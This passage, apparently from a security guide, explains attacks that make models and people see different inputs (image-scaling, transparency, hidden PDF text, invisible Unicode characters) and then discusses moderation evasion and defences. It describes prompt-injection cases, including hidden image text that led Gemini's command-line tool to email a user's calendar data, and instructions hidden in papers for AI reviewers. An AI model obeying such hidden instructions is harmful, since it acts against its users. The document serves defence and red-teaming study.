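All the code involved works as intended, so this isn't a decoder flaw. It also differs from an evasion attack that adds faint noise to a picture, where the person and the model receive the same pixels but interpret them differently. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a resizing attack would work even on a model that no noise could fool, since the model receives a normal picture of whatever the attacker chose. Better training therefore doesn't help, but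 the operator can change the software that prepares the file.

An input that people and the model read differently can cause harm in two ways. As *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) describes, a person may see something harmless while the model receives something malicious, or see forbidden content that the model marks as harmless.

### Image resizing

Many vision models accept pictures of only one size, such as 224 by 224 pixels, so the service has to shrink larger ones. The simplest method keeps one pixel from each small area and discards the rest. Shrinking a picture from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 250 by 250 keeps 62,500 of its million pixels, or about 6%. An attacker who alters only those pixels can choose everything the model receives, while a person looking at the original mostly sees the unaltered ones. More elaborate methods blend neighbouring pixels, but they often give some much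 more weight than others, which leaves a milder form of the same weakness.

*Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) described the attack, and Xiao, Chen and colleagues tested it in *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) on image-recognition services from Microsoft, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent. They altered 935 pictures, none of them of sheep, so that each would become a picture of a sheep when the service shrank it. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labelled every one as a sheep or a goat, and Microsoft tagged more than 60% as sheep with a confidence above 0.9.

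The researchers had only ordinary customer access, and the companies didn't disclose how they resized images. But there are few common resizing methods and sizes, so the researchers could work out both within minutes using about 150 test images. Secrecy offered very little protection here. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed the problem and began fixing it, and Microsoft acknowledged it and discussed possible solutions with the researchers.

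The same problem later appeared in AI assistants. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrated pictures that looked harmless at full size but showed text instructions when shrunk. The pictures worked on several Google products, including Gemini's website, its API and Google Assistant, and on an assistant called Genspark. In the most serious demonstration, a user gave such a picture to Gemini's command-line tool, which then emailed the user's calendar data to the attacker. The tool's connection to other software was configured to approve every action automatically. Trail of Bits gives no success rates and doesn't say how Google or Genspark responded.

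Accepting pictures of different sizes is optional. An operator can refuse every picture that isn't exactly the size the model needs. This suits a factory camera but, as Xiao and colleagues accept, not a website where people upload pictures of all sizes.

Another remedy is to give every pixel equal weight when shrinking the image. If the service averages each block of four by four pixels, changing one pixel from black to white moves the result by only a sixteenth of the full range. The attacker has to change most of the block to get the colour they want, and a person would probably notice. In *Adversarial Preprocessing*, Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) developed a defence for the resizing step that they say prevents every variant of the attack, and they tested it against attackers who knew about it. Trail of Bits is more sceptical of seeking the least vulnerable method and would rather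 limit the size of uploads so that no shrinking is necessary. An operator can do both by setting a limit that most pictures already meet and shrinking the rest with equal-weight averaging.

### Transparency and animation

A PNG file can store an opacity for each pixel as well as its colour. The software that displays it is supposed to blend the two:

displayed value = opacity × pixel's value + (1 − opacity) × background's value.

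A black pixel with 20% opacity appears light grey on a white page (0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 255 = 204, on the usual scale from 0 for black to 255 for white). If the service drops the opacity layer, the model receives plain black. Two people can also see different pictures if their page backgrounds differ, because the same pixel appears black on a black page.

*Transparency Attacks* (2024) explains that services drop an image's transparency layer partly so they can treat a PNG like a JPEG, which has no transparency. *Exploiting Alpha Transparency In Language And Vision-Based AI Systems* (2024) reports that images exploiting this fooled sixteen vision systems. In one test, people saw a chart of a rising share price, while the February 2024 version of GPT-4 with vision described a falling one. The method was limited to greyscale layers of roughly matching brightness.

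*AlphaDog* (Xia and Chen, 2025) presents a version of the attack that needs no queries to the target system. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2025), which applies the idea to video, reports a 100% success rate for AlphaDog. That is plausible for any system that ignores the opacity layer, since the model receives the attacker's picture. The weakness is in the software that processes images before they reach the model, so a system that blends the layers correctly should be immune.

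Animation can cause a similar mismatch. Anthropic's rule of using only the first frame is predictable, but if that frame lasts a fiftieth of a second in a five-second loop, the model receives only an image that a person hardly sees.

### Hidden text in PDFs

A PDF can store the text of a page separately from its appearance. Searchable scans rely on this, displaying the scanned image with a layer of invisible text behind it. The file can also contain its own fonts, which determine how each character code appears on the page.

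Software that extracts text from a document may not get what a reader sees. Xiao and colleagues mention an attack by Markwood and colleagues, who altered the fonts inside PDFs to mislead online services that process documents. Authors can also hide text by making it white or extremely small. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 research papers contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise the work. One professor defended the instructions as a trap for lazy reviewers who used AI when they weren't supposed to.

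A service can avoid most of this by turning each page into an image and giving the model the image. This takes more computation, and the model may misread characters that the text layer would have supplied exactly.

### Invisible and look-alike characters

Plain text has the same problem. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, covers nearly all the world's writing systems, so it includes characters that look identical and characters that have no visible shape. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, tested four kinds of manipulation:

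- invisible characters, such as a space with no width
- look-alikes, such as the Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "a"
- control characters that make text appear in a different order from the one in which it is stored
- deletion characters, which make other characters disappear on the screen but not in the data

Google Translate turned "paypal" into the Russian word for "father" when the researchers replaced one Latin "a" with a Cyrillic one. They attacked open models and commercial services from companies including Google, Microsoft and IBM, using only ordinary queries. Every system was vulnerable to at least three of the four kinds of manipulation. Finding the changes took between 18 seconds and about seven minutes per sentence. Invisible characters had no effect on some models, probably because the software that splits text into tokens discarded them.

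On one task, judging whether two sentences contradict each other, attackers who could see the model's scores got the answer they wanted up to 80.0% of the time, compared with 79.6% for attackers who saw only the label. Withholding the scores would have barely reduced their success rate.

Before Boucher, Pajola and colleagues reported the problem, Google returned about 990 million results for "The meaning of life", but none when the phrase contained 250 invisible characters. In *Boosting Big Brother*, they went on to manipulate results on both Google and Bing.

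These tests used models that predate current chatbots, but *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) confirmed that invisible and look-alike characters still survive text messaging, and that messages containing them look normal on Android phones and iPhones. Operators can test their own models with garak, which includes all four kinds of manipulation.

Removing invisible characters is easy, but some of them have legitimate uses. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) explains that one of them keeps apart two letters that would otherwise join. Persian uses it inside common words. Look-alikes are harder to remove safely, because a Cyrillic "a" is an ordinary letter in Russian. Unicode has a standard procedure for merging different codes for the same character, such as the two ways of storing "é", but it deliberately does not merge Cyrillic letters with Latin ones.

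Boucher and colleagues also tried converting the text to an image and reading it back with character-recognition software. This stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most that used look-alike characters. It lowered the quality score of ordinary translations by 6.2%, because the software sometimes misread normal text. But they tested it on attacks prepared without this defence in mind, so an attacker who studied the recognition software might do better.

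### Converting every input to one form

All these attacks depend on the file having more than one reasonable interpretation. Canonicalisation converts every input to one standard form before anything else uses it, so the operator chooses the interpretation once.

Suppose a customer sends a shop's support chatbot a picture of a damaged parcel. The file is an animated WebP with 12 frames of 2,000 by 1,500 pixels and some transparency. Its metadata, the information stored alongside the picture, includes the location and a note that the picture needs turning by 90 degrees. The service could process it as follows:

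1. Decode the file once and keep only the first frame. Each of its 3 million pixels has three colour values and an opacity, which makes 12 million bytes. Everything from here on uses these values and never goes back to the file.
2. Flatten the transparency onto a white background. The black pixel with 20% opacity becomes a grey of 204, and the opacity layer is gone.
3. Turn the picture as the metadata instructs, then discard the metadata. If the service discarded the note first, the model would receive the parcel lying on its side while the customer's phone showed it upright.
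4. Shrink the picture to 750 by 1,000 pixels by averaging each block of two by two. A block with the values 204, 255, 255 and 255 becomes 242.
5. Write the result to a new PNG file. The other 11 frames and anything else attached to the original are left behind.
6. Send the new file to the model, show the same file to the customer and to any staff who review the conversation, and keep it in the log.

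The last step is easy to get wrong. Trail of Bits found that Google's Vertex AI Studio showed the full-size picture while the model received the shrunken one. Even an operator who shows the new file can bring the difference back by sending the model's provider a picture larger than it accepts, because the provider will shrink it again. Browsers resize pictures too, and Xiao and colleagues found that the same file could look different in different browsers. The operator should therefore produce the picture at the size that both the model and the screen will use.

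The decoder in the first step still handles the attacker's file, so canonicalisation doesn't replace the format allowlist or the sandbox. For a PDF, the equivalent is to render each page as an image at a fixed resolution. For text, the service removes or resolves the control characters, then stores, displays and submits the same cleaned version.

### What users lose

Converting to one form withholds the optional parts of a format from everyone, including people who use them honestly.

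| Optional part | Standard form | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | White background | A white logo on a transparent background vanishes |
| Animation | First frame | A recording of a fault that appears after two seconds |
| Large size | Longest side 1,000 pixels | Letters 12 pixels high shrink to 6 and may be unreadable |
| Metadata | None | The date and place of an insurance photograph, or a signed record of its origin |
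| PDF text layer | Picture of the page | Exact text, and access for people who use screen readers |
| Invisible characters | None | Correct Persian spelling, and emoji made from several joined symbols |
| Look-alike letters | One alphabet per word | Names and technical terms that mix alphabets on purpose |

The shop's chatbot can do without nearly all of these. An insurer that needs a photograph's date can read it from the metadata and keep it in a separate field, as long as nobody treats it as proof, since the sender could have edited it. A service that reads contracts could cut each page into several full-size pieces instead of shrinking it, which preserves the fine print but takes more computation.

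Blanket rules are hardest to justify for text, because they mostly harm speakers of particular languages. A better rule would allow the Persian joining control between Persian letters and remove it from an English word. Replacing Cyrillic letters only in words that also contain Latin ones would leave ordinary Russian untouched. This rule would miss a word written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes, so the operator might also flag any such word in an English sentence.

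### JPEG compression against faint noise

Simple JPEG compression is sometimes presented as a defence against faint noise as well. The NCSC says it could prevent such an attack "in some cases".

JPEG compression represents each small block of an image as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, then rounds the strength of each pattern. If it rounds one strength to the nearest 20, a true value of 43 becomes 40. If the attacker's noise raises that value to 46, it still becomes 40, so the noise disappears. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can raise it to 51, which becomes 60.

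Guo and colleagues (2018) tested JPEG and four other image transformations as defences against adversarial noise. The strongest kept a classifier more than 60% accurate under attack. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) then attacked the same defences, using full knowledge of the model and the transformation to calculate the noise. Accuracy with the strongest defence fell to 0%.

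Later papers report the same weakness but differ on how much protection remains. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) concludes from earlier work that JPEG is a viable defence only if attackers don't allow for it. *DRIFT* (2026) tested a different kind of attack, which used a specially designed sticker on the gripper of a simulated robot. Without a defence, the sticker made one of the control models fail at essentially every task. Fairly strong JPEG compression cut the attack's success rate to 2%, but an attacker who allowed for the compression raised it back to 28.7%.

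This is much better than the 2018 result, but *DRIFT* includes only one brief test of an adaptive attacker. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no method of attack works, since an attacker needs only one.

Even as an ordinary baseline, JPEG compression gives modest results. In *PDA* (2026), JPEG compression raised the robustness of models that answer questions about pictures from 0.25 to 0.51 on one set of tests and from 0.45 to 0.68 on another.

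Attackers without the model's weights may not need to know about the compression. If they develop the noise by querying the real service, every reply they receive reflects it. JPEG is most useful against noise that someone prepared on a different model and sent without testing. NCSC's remark is therefore correct as worded, and JPEG takes little enough computation to be worth using, but an operator shouldn't count an attack as prevented because of it. Compression also does nothing against a resizing attack if the service shrinks the picture first, since by then the hidden picture has replaced the original.

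### What canonicalisation leaves in place

Canonicalisation ensures that a person could see what the model received, but someone still has to look and notice the problem. For example, text with a brightness of 254 on a white background of 255 passes through all six steps above. A person would see a blank area, but the model still receives slightly different pixel values for the letters. Many services also process pictures with nobody watching. For these services, the main benefit is that an investigator can later open the log and find the exact picture that misled the model.

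Visible instructions also survive conversion to a standard form. If a photograph shows a parcel whose label is printed with an instruction to the assistant to issue a refund, people and the model read the same text. No standard form can remove that label without also removing the addresses and order numbers that the chatbot needs to read.

The operator therefore still has to limit what the model can do after reading a picture. Trail of Bits considers this the strongest defence and recommends requiring the user's confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. In its calendar demonstration, a confirmation request would have given the user a chance to stop the email even though they had not seen the hidden text.

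## Content moderation as a worked case

A moderation system can't avoid untrusted input, because its purpose is to judge strangers' posts. Anyone with an account can submit a post, see whether it stays up, and change it and try again if the platform removes it. A platform that withholds every score therefore still gives evaders the label-only access that was enough for the later attacks on classifiers.

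Retrying also makes a good filter much less effective. If the filter catches a share q of an evader's attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

1 − qⁿ.

If a filter catches 95% of forbidden posts and attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one post through is 5% with one attempt, 14% with three and 64% with 20. Real attempts aren't independent. An evader who learns from each rejection will do better than this, and one who repeats the same trick will do worse.

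Some platforms try to hide moderation decisions by leaving a post visible only to its author, a practice called shadow banning. An evader can detect this by checking from a second account, but an honest member may keep posting for weeks without realising that nobody else can see the posts.

### How much outsiders can see

The four systems below gave outsiders very different amounts of information. The third column matters because a platform can't limit or record attempts made elsewhere.

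| System | What an outsider gets | Can evaders practise unseen by the platform? | Whom the exposure serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | A toxicity score for any text | Yes | Publishers, researchers, people checking their own comments |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Flags and scores in 13 categories | Yes | Developers who set their own limits |
| A platform's internal classifier | Whether a post stays up | No | Readers and authors, who have to see the result |
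| Apple's NeuralHash | The matching model itself | Yes, without sending a single query | Phone owners, whose photos Apple would not have had to inspect |

Perspective is a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that scores how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion. When it launched in 2017, its website let anyone type a phrase and see the score at once. Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) used only that website for *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*. They found that small edits could lower the scores of abusive phrases to the level of harmless ones, and that edits that worked in one phrase tended to work in others.

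The website also let them find mistakes in the other direction. When they added "not" to insults, so that the sentence said someone was not stupid, the scores stayed between 65% and 84%. Outsiders could discover and publish this fault only because the scores were public, and they went on finding faults for years. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, reported "troubling shortcomings" in several categories even after a major update.

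Hosseini and colleagues suggested suspending users whose comments repeatedly fail the check. That works only if the platform sees the failures. A newspaper could suspend a reader after ten rejected comments, but it would not know about drafts the reader first tested on Jigsaw's website.

Developers had to apply for access to the Perspective API, though Jigsaw's criteria for accepting them were unclear. According to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and its users included the New York Times and Vox Media. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says it will close the service on 31 December 2026 and offers no help with moving to another. It gives falling demand for a standalone tool as one reason and doesn't mention evasion.

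OpenAI's free moderation endpoint accepts text and images, and returns a yes-or-no flag and a score from 0 to 1 for each category, such as harassment or violence. In early 2024, Hayase and colleagues used these scores to evade the earlier, text-only model nearly every time, although about a third of their test texts had passed unchanged. The result may not apply to the current model, which OpenAI introduced that September (*Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, 2024).

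The scores are useful to developers because they can set their own limits. In an example from OpenAI's *Moderation*, a frame from a war film scores about 0.86 for violence. A children's game might block anything above 0.2, while a military museum might allow that frame. If developers received only flags, both would have to accept OpenAI's limit.

But the score in the example has 16 decimal places, more than developers need for limits that OpenAI warns they may have to adjust as it upgrades the model. Rounding scores to two decimal places would barely affect developers and would hide the smallest score changes from someone testing one edit at a time, though larger changes would still show.

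According to OpenAI's reference page *Moderations*, the company also has a separate classifier for images of child sexual abuse, which returns scores too. If a provider restricted a classifier like this to approved organisations, platforms could still set their own score thresholds, but people trying to evade detection would lose an easy way to test their attempts.

Apple's NeuralHash exposed the most. It was a perceptual hash, a program that turns a picture into a short code that should stay the same if someone resizes or compresses the picture. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare the codes of photos being uploaded to iCloud with those of known child abuse images. Apple would learn about matches only after an account had about 30 of them. The comparison would run on the phone to protect privacy, so the model had to be there too. Within two weeks of the announcement,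 a developer had extracted a version of it.

Struppek and colleagues reported in 2022 that someone with access to the model could alter a picture so that it no longer matched, or make a harmless picture match. Apple had planned a second, secret hash on its own servers to catch false matches. That would have protected people whose harmless pictures matched, but it couldn't have caught pictures altered to avoid a match. Apple dropped the whole plan in December 2022, after strong criticism from privacy groups.

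Other companies run this kind of matching on their servers and restrict who gets the software. According to OpenAI's *CSAM guidance*, the Tech Coalition, an industry group, sublicenses the PhotoDNA matching program to eligible companies. Users lose the privacy that Apple's design would have offered, because the service has to process their pictures in readable form.

### What spammers did on two platforms

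Laboratory attacks don't show which methods spammers use. *Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019) documents real cases on two Chinese platforms that ban pornography, the Baidu Tieba forums and the microblogging site Sina Weibo. Advertisers of sexual apps, gambling sites and drugs posted altered sexual pictures there with their contact details added.

Between March and August 2018 the researchers downloaded 4,042,698 images, mostly from the 63 busiest Tieba forums. Their software kept images that contained text or a QR code, found any people in them and judged each person separately, so that noise elsewhere in the picture mattered less. It then sent the suspicious images to four ready-made detectors and counted only those that at least one missed. This left 4,353 images, or about one in 930.

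| Detector | Images caught, out of 4,353 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Open NSFW | 1,728 | 39.7% |
| Baidu AipImageCensor | 1,546 | 35.5% |
| Google Cloud Vision | 1,310 | 30.1% |
| Clarifai NSFW | 1,242 | 28.5% |

(The paper prints 30.9% for Google, which doesn't match its own count.) All four detectors missed 35.6% of the images. These figures make the detectors look worse than they were, because the sample leaves out every altered image that all four caught.

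Most of the alterations, such as added noise or blurring, were crude and easy to see. The spammers didn't need to hide them from people, since the pictures had to attract customers. Yuan and colleagues also searched for the faint, calculated noise that academic research concentrates on and found none. To check that their software wasn't missing it, they made 200 images with this kind of noise, and the software caught 196.

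The spammers therefore probably used a fixed set of tricks and didn't use scores to search for weak points, so withholding scores would have done little to stop them. The textbook chapter *Security and Privacy* similarly describes email spammers as working mostly by trial and error.

The spammers' repetition gave platforms a better opportunity to block them. On Tieba, 251 accounts posted the same picture a total of 4,171 times. In the largest campaign, 1,238 of the 1,325 images were variations on a single picture. A platform that keeps a record of the images it removes can easily block exact copies and may catch some variations. This may work less well now that spammers can generate a new picture for every post.

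Limits on new accounts would have caught only some of the spammers, because others had hijacked established accounts. Yuan and colleagues report 377 hijacked accounts in their detailed analysis but 1,676 in their introduction. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts involved, but 399 of the 472 Weibo accounts were still active.

The results may not apply elsewhere. In a smaller check of Twitter, the researchers found 6 such images among 80,000, a rate about 14 times lower. They think China's stricter enforcement gives advertisers more reason to alter their pictures.

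More recent evidence mostly concerns ordinary posts. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation in which Perspective detected hate speech very poorly under real conditions, though still better than academic models. If a filter misses many forbidden posts as written, the people posting them don't need its scores to get past it. Platforms know more about evasion than outsiders do, but the error rates they publish mostly cover posts they acted on and include little information about the ones they missed.

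### Reasons and scores

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, limits how much a platform can keep to itself. Under Article 17, a service that removes or demotes a user's post or suspends their account has to give them a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement has to cover:

- what the restriction is, where it applies and for how long
- the facts behind the decision and, where relevant, whether it followed a complaint
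- whether the service used software to find the post or make the decision
- the law or the platform's rule that the post broke
- how to challenge the decision

This also rules out most secret shadow banning. One exception, for deceptive commercial content posted in high volume, probably covers much of the advertising that Yuan and colleagues studied. A platform can therefore withhold its reasons from bulk spammers while giving them to everyone else. Platforms above a certain size must also accept complaints for at least six months and can't leave them entirely to software.

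Nothing on the list requires a score. Suppose a forum removes a post and tells its author "harassment 0.83, limit 0.80". An evader can use the score to guide the next edit, but it doesn't help an honest author find the sentence that caused the problem. If the forum instead writes that the second sentence insults another member and breaks rule 4, the author can rewrite the sentence or explain that it was a joke between friends.

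A score can also mislead the person who receives it. Perspective's scores don't measure how severe a comment is, and Hartmann and colleagues explain that Jigsaw adjusted them using equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments. Suppose that under those conditions a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance that a comment was toxic, or odds of 4 to 1. On a forum where only 2% of comments are toxic, the odds would be

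4 × (2 / 98) ≈ 0.08,

which is a chance of less than 8%. An author whose comment scored "80% toxic" would get entirely the wrong idea.

Reasons help evaders too, because they show which part of a post to change. But an evader gets only one reason per rejected post and risks an account to get it, since the forum can suspend the account after several serious violations. Vague reasons would slow evaders a little and make it much harder for honest users to appeal.

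Researchers have a stronger claim to a filter's scores, since they may want to check whether it treats some groups' posts more harshly. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. If granting a request would create significant security weaknesses, the platform can ask for changes to it.

Researchers need notice of changes to a model as well as access to its scores. Hartmann and colleagues examined 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, and report that Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers. When other researchers rescored a popular set of test prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. Once the service closes, nobody will be able to repeat the older measurements. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9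 million pieces of text so that some study of the tool can continue.

### A gardening forum

In this invented example, 20,000 gardeners use a forum to discuss plants and post photographs of sick ones. The forum's owners start by listing the required functionality. Members need to post text and still photographs, get answers the same day and challenge a removal. The forum checks posts with OpenAI's moderation endpoint, and a few volunteers review the difficult cases.

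| Item | Decision | Need | Attack removed | Substitute route left | Users harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formats | JPEG and PNG only | Photographs of plants | Flaws in other decoders | Flaws in these two decoders | Members with pictures in other formats |
| Animation | Withhold | None | Forbidden frames after a harmless first one | Links to animations elsewhere | Someone who wants to show how an insect moves |
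| File size | 10 MB, then shrink to 1,600 pixels | Enough detail to identify a leaf disease | Huge files that overload the server | Many small files | Members who want to share full-size pictures |
| Public test endpoint | Withhold | None | Free practice on the forum's own settings | Practice on OpenAI's service, or real posts | Members who want to check a draft |
| Returned scores | Volunteers only | Volunteers review the worst posts first | Searches guided by the forum's scores | The decision itself, or OpenAI's scores | Almost nobody |
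| Decision delay | 15 minutes for new accounts | Answers the same day | Rapid retries | Hijacked accounts, or many accounts at once | New members in a hurry |
| Appeal text | Give the rule, the passage and the role of software | A chance to correct or challenge the decision | Searches guided by a score in the notice | The reason shows which part to change | Few, if the reason is specific |
| Researcher access | On application | Independent checks for bias | Anonymous collection of scores | A false application or a leak | Researchers who can't prove who they are |

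The forum has to identify formats from the files' contents rather than their names. Yuan and colleagues found that every image on Tieba had a name ending in ".jpg", even if it was a PNG or an animated GIF. The moderation tool also has to read every format the forum accepts, and some tools read very few. Hive's *CSAM Detection*, the documentation for a commercial classifier, lists only JPG and PNG for images. The forum makes one flattened, shrunken copy of each picture and uses it for both the classifier and the members, so that the classifier checks what members see.

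Seven of the 13 categories in OpenAI's endpoint, including hate and harassment, apply only to text. The forum therefore has to extract any writing from a picture and submit it separately. Otherwise its members could see a hateful slogan in a photograph that the endpoint had never checked for hate.

Withholding a test endpoint protects the forum less than a reader might infer from the table. Anyone can open an OpenAI account and try posts on the same model for free, so the forum can't withhold that model's scores. It can add checks that outsiders can't query, such as a private list of pictures it has already removed, the age of the account and reports from trusted members. It should review reports before retraining a filter on them, because otherwise a group of members could train the filter to remove harmless posts.

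The delay applies to posts from accounts less than a month old, and the forum announces acceptance and rejection at the same time. An evader who needs 2,000 attempts, each based on the result of the last, would take about three weeks on one account. But someone who sends 20 unrelated versions from 20 accounts waits only 15 minutes, so the delay works better against searches that build on earlier results than against ordinary spam. The forum also limits each account to ten pictures an hour so that one person can't delay everyone else's posts by filling the queue.

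Detailed appeal notices take up volunteers' time. If the forum removes 60 posts a day and one author in ten appeals, the volunteers have six appeals to read each day. That is manageable, and each successful appeal shows them a mistake in the filter. For example, a gardening forum might find that the endpoint sometimes flags advice on killing slugs as violence.

The forum is far too small for Article 40 to apply, so it can set its own terms for researchers. It could offer them a sample of decisions from three months ago, with names removed, along with the scores, limits and model version used at the time. Old limits are less useful to an evader if the forum has since changed them.

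### An artists' site

A site where illustrators sell stickers and short animations could keep six of the eight answers but would have to change the two on formats and animation.

Stickers need transparent backgrounds, so the site can't flatten every picture onto white. Yuan and colleagues found a real advertisement that showed one picture against a white background and a different one against black. The site could offer visitors only those two backgrounds, check each sticker on both and reject it if either version fails. This doubles the number of checks, and buyers could still see something different if they put the sticker on a red page. Visitors who would prefer another background colour lose a little convenience, but artists keep the transparency they need.

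The site also has to accept animated GIFs, so it must run another decoder, preferably in a sandbox. Checking only the first frame would be unsafe, because Yuan and colleagues found that animation was very common among the altered advertisements. Their software needed 2.3 seconds per image on one ordinary machine, so checking all 120 frames of a ten-second animation at 12 frames a second would take about four and a half minutes.

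The site can save time by skipping frames that closely resemble the last one it checked. Comparing each frame only with the previous one would be less safe, because a picture can change completely in small steps. Artists with long animations would have to wait or split them up. A volunteer would also need to watch some animations at normal speed, since the classifier judges single frames and visitors see them in sequence.
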